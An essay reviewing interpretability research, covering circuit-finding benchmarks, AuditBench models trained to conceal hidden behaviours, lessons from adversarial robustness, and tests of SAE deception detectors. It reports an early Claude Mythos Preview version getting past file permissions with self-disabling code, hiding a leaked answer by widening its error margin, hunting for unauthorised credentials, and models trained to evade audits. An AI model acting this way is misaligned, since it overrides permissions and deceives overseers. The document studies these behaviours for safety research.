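Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a broader benchmark for language models, with four tasks ranging from choosing the right name in a sentence to answering school science questions. One half of it tests methods for finding circuits. Let *m* measure how strongly a network prefers the right answer to an alternative. The faithfulness of a circuit *C* in a network *N* is

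*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)),

where ∅ is the network with every component ablated. If *m* is 0 for the ablated network, 4 for the whole network and 3 for the circuit, *f* is 0.75. Mueller and colleagues calculate *f* for circuits of many sizes and measure how far it is from 1 on average, so a score of 0 is best. Comparing whole curves prevents a method from winning through a convenient choice of circuit size, which was a major source of disagreement in Mahale's study.

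On the names task in a small Qwen model, where lower scores are better, random circuits scored 0.72. A method that estimates each connection's effect from a single gradient scored 0.15, and a later version that averages several gradients improved this to 0.02 on the same task. Measuring every connection's effect directly gave an almost perfect score of 0.02 on GPT-2. But the benchmark also includes a network trained to contain a known circuit, and there the same method scored 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the 0.44 for random guesses. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for this slow method, which may be part of the reason. Even so, a circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour need not contain the right connections.

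The other half of the benchmark tests whether a method can find a particular variable inside a network. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one, and a researcher thinks they have found the activations that store the carry. The researcher replaces those activations with the ones from 30 + 47, which needs no carry. If they are right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that have the expected effect, averaged over layers.

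| Variable and model | Directions learned for that variable | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| A city's continent, Gemma 2 | 75 | 66 | 64 |
| Position of the right answer in science questions, Gemma 2 | 76 | 63 | 54 |
| Position of the right answer in colour questions, Llama 3.1 | 77 | 66 | 58 |
| The carried one in addition, Llama 3.1 | 54 | 47 | 38 |

SAE features did no better than the neurons they were meant to replace. The learned directions did better than both in these cases, so the repair partly succeeded. Directions are often better units than neurons, but SAEs don't reliably find the right ones. The comparison favours the learned directions because researchers trained them to find the variable in question, whereas SAE training didn't target any particular variable. Scores for the carry variable were low for every method, and the models may not contain that variable.

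Mueller and colleagues conclude that the field has made real progress. The public summary of *MIB* says that some methods, generally newer ones, were consistently more effective. The circuit results mostly support this, but the SAE results show that a newer method can become popular without performing better on this benchmark.

Other researchers improved some of these scores in a competition later in 2025, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, but only one team entered the contest for finding variables. That team raised Llama's score for a city's continent from 75 to 84 and for its country from 58 to 70, but the score for the carried one did not improve. One of the team's two methods used a flexible non-linear network to transform the activations. Arad and colleagues warn that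 such a network can seem to find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't contain. The team's simpler method did about as well, which is somewhat reassuring, but the organisers still want more controls.

### Models trained to conceal a behaviour

None of the models in that benchmark had been trained to hide anything. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing a fictional model with that behaviour.

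The researchers then trained the models not to confess. An automated attacker looked for prompts that made a model admit its behaviour, and another model rewrote the answers to remove the admission. The weaker form of training used only the rewritten answers, while the stronger form also penalised the original confessions. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of fourteen behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two kinds of concealment training.

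An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tools were external ones that used another model to write many varied prompts. The most successful of these had the target continue plain text outside the chat format, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. The next table shows how much the five internal tools added, on average, to chat alone.

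| How the model learned the behaviour | Weaker concealment training | Stronger concealment training |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | less than 1 point either way | −3.8 points |

The last column is evidence against a common argument for interpretability, that a model can learn to control its words more easily than its activations. The researchers trained the models only against attacks on their words, so by that argument internal tools should have kept their advantage when external ones lost theirs, but they didn't. A commenter who was fairly pessimistic about internal tools had put this outcome among the least likely tenth of possibilities. Another replied that the result counts mainly against today's methods, since researchers have explored only a small part of what internal tools could do.

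External tools also did poorly on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training. On these models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. The external tools had won mostly on models trained on documents, and continuing plain text tends to make such a model reproduce its training material. So the benchmark does not show that external tools will win on models that acquire a hidden behaviour in some other way.

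The investigating agent caused some of the failures. For a model that cheated on programming tests, SAE features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about code and puzzles. Steering the models for honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued these false leads.

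*AuditBench* also contains a success for interpretability that other researchers can check, because the models and the agent are public. Some models criticised proposed AI laws but otherwise behaved normally. In one of them, trained on documents with the weaker concealment, the agent found the behaviour in only one of 16 attempts using chat. It succeeded in eight attempts with SAE features related to AI governance, and in 14 with activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words. It also succeeded in 15 with two external tools, so the case shows that internal tools can find a hidden behaviour, but not that they were necessary.

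Sheshadri and colleagues point out that this kind of narrow training leaves unusually readable traces, so behaviours that emerge more gradually may be harder to find. Their main results also come from a single base model. A better investigator might learn more from the same evidence.

### A field that had an exact score

Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers have had the kind of scoreboard that interpretability's critic wanted. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, attackers may usually change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A defended network's score is the percentage of pictures it still classifies correctly. Networks trained on attacked images in 2018 scored about 45%. The best score was about 66% by the end of 2020 and about 74% in 2024, so gains slowed from roughly eight points a year to two.

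In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk from around 2024, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini calls this a plateau. He had been optimistic in 2020, because extending the earlier results in a straight line gave about 90% by the time of the talk. By then the field had produced more than nine thousand papers. Carlini suggests that the problem may have been too hard, since the attacker has full access to the model and can alter every pixel.

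The score did not prevent false claims either. Carlini wrote paper after paper showing that published defences didn't work, even though checking a defence is simple in principle. Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its error, and an attacker uses the same procedure to adjust the picture so that the error grows. In his example, from a leading security conference, the defended network classified 92% of normal pictures correctly. When he ran the developers' own attack on some of the pictures, accuracy rose to 100%. An attack that improves accuracy is probably going in the wrong direction, so Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse it, and accuracy fell to 5%.

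Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) say in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that most new improvised defences eventually proved flawed, often under standard attacks that already existed. They blame researchers for pursuing higher scores without testing them rigorously. Simple checks could have caught many mistakes. For example, a stronger attack should do at least as well as a weaker one. An attacker with no limits should always succeed, since they can replace the whole image, so if a defence survives, the attack is faulty.

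Schwinn and colleagues fear that research on defending language models will repeat the field's earlier failures, and that progress will be harder to measure. It is easy to check whether an image classifier still labels a cat correctly, but people disagree about which of a language model's answers are harmful, and automated attacks on language models are weaker than attacks by skilled humans. Schwinn and colleagues therefore want researchers to study narrower problems, measure different harms separately and use open models so that others can repeat the work. Carlini shares their worry. He says he can tell within two days whether a defence for an image classifier works, but he doesn't think anyone can do this for a language model.

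People like Carlini eliminated bad ideas for protecting image classifiers by designing attacks for particular defences. The critic gives too much credit to the public scoreboard, whose exact scores put the results beyond dispute and let everyone see when progress slowed. Interpretability researchers have only recently begun to build anything similar. *AuditBench* comes closest to including an opponent, but its models learned to resist questions rather than to defeat particular internal tools, so even its discouraging results may be better than they would be against a determined opponent.

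Research on adversarial images is also a warning against expecting a field to succeed because it is young. Researchers had a clear goal, automatic attacks and more than ten years, but after nine thousand papers their progress had plateaued far short of worst-case reliability. Carlini advises AI safety researchers to choose problems that don't require solving adversarial robustness first. A method for describing an ordinary trained network can meet that condition, but a detector that has to work on every input an opponent might choose cannot, because it is itself a classifier that someone is trying to fool.

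## Evidence that would separate a young field from a stalled one

The flattening of scores in research on adversarial images was more informative than any single broken defence. Attackers would have broken most new defences whether or not the field was improving, but the scores would probably have kept rising if it was. Likewise, an observation about interpretability helps to decide whether the field is progressing or stalled only if it is more likely in one case than in the other.

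### What one more successful attack is worth

Suppose "progressing" means that researchers will repair most of the weaknesses attackers find today within five years, and "stalled" means that they will repair few of them. As with a confirmed prediction, each new observation multiplies the odds, here the odds that the field is stalled, by

P(observation | stalled) / P(observation | progressing).

Suppose, for illustration, that a new attack on a popular method has a 0.99 chance of succeeding if the field is stalled and a 0.90 chance if it is progressing. Nobody has measured these probabilities. With these numbers, a successful attack multiplies the odds that the field is stalled by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. Someone who began with even odds should raise their estimate that the field is stalled only from 50% to about 52%.

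Suppose that five years later, researchers try the same class of attack on the methods then in use, and it still works with the same effort. If this had a 0.8 chance of happening in a stalled field and a 0.2 chance in a progressing one, it multiplies the odds that the field is stalled by 4 and raises the probability to 81%. If the attack no longer works with that effort, the result multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.8 and lowers the probability to 22%.

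| Initial chance that the field is stalled | After one new attack succeeds | After the same class of attack still works five years later |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 52% |
| 50% | 52% | 81% |
| 80% | 81% | 95% |

It would take about 15 new, independent attacks, each with a multiplier of 1.1, to match that one later result. Attacks that exploit the same weakness are not independent.

A patient defender might say that even a healthy young field would have a 0.7 chance of still being vulnerable after five years. The later result then has a multiplier of only 0.8/0.7, and the final figure drops from 81% to 56%. But this assumption also makes success weaker evidence of progress. If the attack stops working, the odds in favour of progress rise by a factor of 0.3/0.2, or 1.5, instead of 4.

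"The same cost" also needs a definition. Money is a poor measure because computing gets cheaper and attackers improve, so the price of an attack can fall even while methods get better. It is fairer to run the latest attack on both the old method and the new one. If the attack takes an hour to fool the old method and 100 hours to fool the new one, methods have improved.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

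A field can get better at describing networks while making no progress towards assurance, so each kind of claim needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Describes | Predictions stated in advance come true on new inputs or interventions | A rival explanation predicts the results better |
| Describes | Analysts find a planted mechanism without knowing what it is | They miss it, or report mechanisms that nobody planted |
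| Describes | Other analysts make their own reasonable choices and reach the same conclusion | Their conclusions conflict |
| Helps | The method beats the strongest simple baseline on a task and data chosen beforehand | The baseline does as well for the same effort |
| Assures | Successful attacks cost more with each new version of the method | The same class of attack keeps working at the same cost |
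| Assures | The method survives independent adaptive attacks with a stated budget | An attack succeeds within the budget |

The wording of a description determines which predictions it has to get right. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims into three levels, where evidence at one level does not justify a claim at the next. One example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusals from a layer's activations, researchers can say that refusal is decodable there. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they can say that the intervention works under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks. The third level concerns a single event, such as what change would have made the model refuse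 a particular jailbreak that succeeded.

The most useful predictions distinguish between explanations that both fit the existing results. Peiris (2026) discusses two explanations for directions associated with emotions in Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The directions might represent emotions that drive the model's behaviour, or they might be a rough summary of its situation that people read as emotion. Anthropic had reported SAE features, but not these emotion directions, for episodes in which the model hid what it was doing. Peiris proposes measuring the directions in those episodes to help decide between the two explanations.

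Planted mechanisms allow more exact tests. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides artificial activations made from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Researchers can check whether each feature an SAE learns is active when the closest true feature is active, and inactive when it isn't. The test is blind only if the people tuning the SAE don't know the true features.

A method's survival under attack is weak evidence unless we know how many attempts it survived. If 500 independent attempts all fail, the success rate per attempt is probably below 0.6%, since a rate that high would leave only about a 5% chance of no successes. But if the rate is just under 0.6%, an attacker who makes 5,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once. This estimate also holds only if future attackers are no more skilled than the ones in the test.

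Some researchers hope to certify methods as well as attack them. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) proposes a framework for certifying SAEs that uses a copy of the model in which the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. Certifying that the copy makes the same predictions as the model would show that the SAE had kept the information needed for those predictions, but not that people had named its features correctly.

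### One claim from start to finish

One example is the claim that an SAE feature detects deception. Results in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) might lead someone to try building such a detector, though the card does not report that Anthropic has built one. In one episode, an early version of the model lacked permission to edit some files. It got around this by adding code to a settings file that would run with more access than the model had been given, and it designed the code to disable itself afterwards. A feature representing concealed or deceptive actions was active while the model wrote the line that activated the exploit.

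In another episode, the model accidentally saw the answer to its task in database records it had been told not to read. It submitted that answer but widened the margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active at the time. No worrying features had been active when it wrote the query that exposed the answer, which suggests that such features do not activate every time something goes wrong.

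These are only two transcripts, and Anthropic examined them because the model had covered something up. An analyst who searches a large dictionary of features after the event may find some with suitable names by chance. In a third case, features related to secrecy were active while the model worked around a safety check, but another tool suggested that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the evasion rather than a belief that it was wrong.

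To test whether a feature tracks deception, researchers would choose the feature and a threshold in advance, then apply them to new transcripts, including honest discussions of lying and lies told in bland language. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, ran a similar test on features that seemed to represent reasoning. When they inserted a few associated words or word fragments into text that contained no reasoning, between 45% and 90% of the candidate features became active. A "deception" feature that responded mainly to the word "secretly" would fail in the same way.

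Existing deception features have already done badly on unfamiliar lies. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had 38 language models play a party game where lying about their allegiance was the easiest way to win. Every model lied at least once. In the model whose features they examined, one feature for secrecy was reliably active, but features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were mostly inactive. The researchers then strengthened and weakened more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B, and it kept lying. Similar changes to a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas, so the steering tool could work. The study is preliminary, and some models played the game only twice.

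Testing for blind recovery is harder because researchers disagree about which examples are deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that the field lacks examples it can confidently label as strategic deception. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be acting on reflex, like an opossum playing dead, rather than strategically, like a poker player bluffing. It is also unclear whether a model that lies while playing a character is deceiving anyone. The features that did not activate in DeLeeuw and colleagues' game could therefore have missed a deception, or the model might have represented the game as role play.

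Some studies avoid having to establish intent by labelling behaviour. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) counts a response as deceptive unless the model reveals a secret key, so even an open refusal would count as deception. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) finds information in a model's activations that predicts deceptive behaviour before it happens, but warns that this is not direct evidence of deceptive intent. Researchers can already test whether a feature predicts certain behaviour, but not yet whether it predicts intent.

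The claim holds up no better against a baseline. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) trained probes on 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. It compared probes that read Gemma 2's activations directly with probes that read SAE features from the same layer. The table gives AUROC scores for the simplest trained probe, where 0.5 is chance.

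| Kind of lie | Activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing someone of a falsehood about itself, such as that it is human | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful situation | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The SAE features gave no advantage. On the last kind of lie, both probes tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. Moustafa and colleagues did not test for statistical significance, so the small differences between the columns may be due to chance. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of lie, using activations taken after a follow-up question, scored between 0.61 and 0.92. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from applying a probe trained on one kind of lie to another.

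To be useful for assurance, the feature would also have to survive attacks such as single-word changes, which switched off chosen SAE features in other models about 90% of the time.

The claim meets only the weakest form of the first "describes" row, which is that some features are active in some cases where a model hides what it is doing. It has no support yet in the "helps" or "assures" rows. An investigator could reasonably reread a transcript because the feature was active, but should not skip one because it was inactive.

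Even steering such a feature, by strengthening or weakening it, might not settle what it means. Anthropic steered a feature for "unsafe and risky code" in an episode where the model searched for passwords and other credentials it had not been given. Weakening the feature made the model pursue its task by ordinary means. Strengthening it also reduced the searching, because the model recognised the task as unsafe and refused. The feature clearly affected the searching, but a stronger feature did not lead to more of it.

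### When to demand robustness

Early work on a method would be very slow if every new idea had to survive a well-funded attacker. In *On Interpretability's Robustness* (2023), Léo Dana suggests ordering the work by whether a circuit is simple or complex and whether its explanation is robust.

| | Not robust | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Complex circuit | 2. Proof of complexity | 4. Final product |
| Simple circuit | 1. Proof of concept | 3. Proof of robustness |

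Researchers would start with a proof of concept. Some would then extend it to complex circuits while others made it robust on simple ones, and then they would combine the two. Dana wants researchers to evaluate robustness while they look for more complex circuits, not afterwards. He says he learned about complexity from his own project, which tested whether one direction in a model's activations could classify, steer and erase the concept of gender. Gender turned out to be too complicated, but other researchers managed a similar study with the concept of utility and found that erasing a concept was harder than steering with it.

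Dana uses "robustness" to mean how well the evidence supports an explanation, which is a matter of degree and includes more than resistance to attack. Different requirements can therefore apply at different stages. Even a proof of concept should include controls that are easy to run, such as random networks. Adaptive attacks become necessary when someone wants to use the method against an opponent, and they are worth trying on simple circuits well before that.

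The plan's last step is its weakest, because a technique that makes simple explanations robust may not work on complex ones. Compact proofs and guaranteed error bounds both have this problem in large models. But the simple, robust corner of the grid is still a good place to look for signs of a stall. If researchers can't make explanations of small circuits robust after many years, they have little reason to expect success with large ones. This kind of stall has happened with adversarial images, where defences remained weak even on small pictures from ten classes.

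### Who should set the standards

Somebody has to decide which controls are compulsory, which baseline is strong enough and how large a budget attackers should get. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) proposes that researchers work out guidelines in public, using an online platform for replications, negative results and criticisms too small for a paper. Researchers would use this material to argue for or against each guideline, and professional auditors could consult the arguments. The platform would also record what each claim depends on and warn people following a claim if one of its assumptions proved false.

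Lan and colleagues hope to catch mistakes like one in their imagined audit of a medical model, which labels descriptions of patients as urgent or not urgent. Researchers say they have found the parts of the model responsible, but their only evidence is that restoring those parts' activations raises the probability of "urgent". This probability could rise from 0.30 to 0.40 while the probability of "not urgent" rises from 0.30 to 0.50, because the model has become less likely to say anything else. The logit difference, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, would then fall from 0 to −0.22, meaning the parts had pushed the model towards the wrong answer. The auditors reject the study because its evidence could mislead in this way, although the rest of its design was sound.

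Lan and colleagues also built a simple tool in which a language model checks a written explanation against ten guidelines. A sample explanation passed eight and failed two because it included no tests of different random starts or other ways of breaking ties when removing parts. The tool can find missing tests, but it checks only the written account, so it could pass a study whose tests were described well but carried out badly.

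One obvious objection to standards is that premature rules could discourage exploration. Lan and colleagues reply that they want to begin a process, not impose finished rules, and that waiting would leave a larger and more confused literature to organise. They also say that nobody should adopt or trust an audit system until people have tested and refined it. Their reply is convincing for controls that researchers have understood for years, such as comparing a method with random networks. It is less convincing for pass marks, because nobody can set a sensible one for detecting strategic deception while researchers disagree about which examples count.

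Mahale proposes a rule that would spare regulators from deciding which analysis is correct. A company would list all the settings a competent analyst could defend, run them, and report the share that led to the most common conclusion. With a tolerance of 20%, that share would have to be at least 80%. In his study of GPT-2 it was 41.1%, so the explanation would fail. A company could pass by listing only settings that agree, so someone else should approve the list.

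Researchers are best placed to write the minimum controls, because they know how their methods go wrong. Regulators and others who answer for the consequences should set the pass mark, because it should depend on the harm a mistake could cause. A tool that misses one lie in five may be good enough to choose which transcripts people read first, but not to approve a model for release. The attackers should be independent of the people who built the tool, because a company that hires its own attackers can decide when they stop.

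### Deadlines and the decision to rely on a method

People judge a field's progress by comparing its methods at two dates, but they decide whether to rely on a method by checking what it can do at the time against what the job requires.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a hidden fault, and a scan wrongly flags 5% of sound models. If the scan misses a fraction *m* of faulty models, the chance that a model with a clean scan is faulty is

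0.1*m* / (0.1*m* + 0.9 × 0.95).

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the scan misses 40% of faulty models today, that researchers halve this figure every year, and that a company will release a model only if the chance of a fault is below 1%.

| Years from now | Faulty models the scan misses | Chance of a fault after a clean scan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 20% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 10% | 1.2% |
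| 3 | 5% | 0.6% |

If the company has to decide in a year, it should not release the model based on the scan, even though the field is progressing quickly. If the scan had instead missed 5% of faulty models for the past ten years, the field would be stalled, but the company could rely on the scan. Changing the deadline changes which row of the table applies but doesn't affect how fast the field improves.

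If nothing better will be ready before a deadline, an imperfect scan that catches some faults is still worth running as an extra check, provided that a clean result does not replace other checks. Anthropic used interpretability in roughly this way before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, when it tried SAE features and other methods as practical tools within a much broader assessment. But using a method under pressure doesn't make it more accurate, and a company's decision to use it is not evidence that the field has advanced.

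The miss rates in the table would have to come from tests on known faults, but a model that had learned to hide its faults might pass the scan every time. If it did, a clean result would leave a 10.5% chance of a fault, slightly higher than the original 10%, because the scan would have wrongly flagged some sound models and caught none of the faulty ones.
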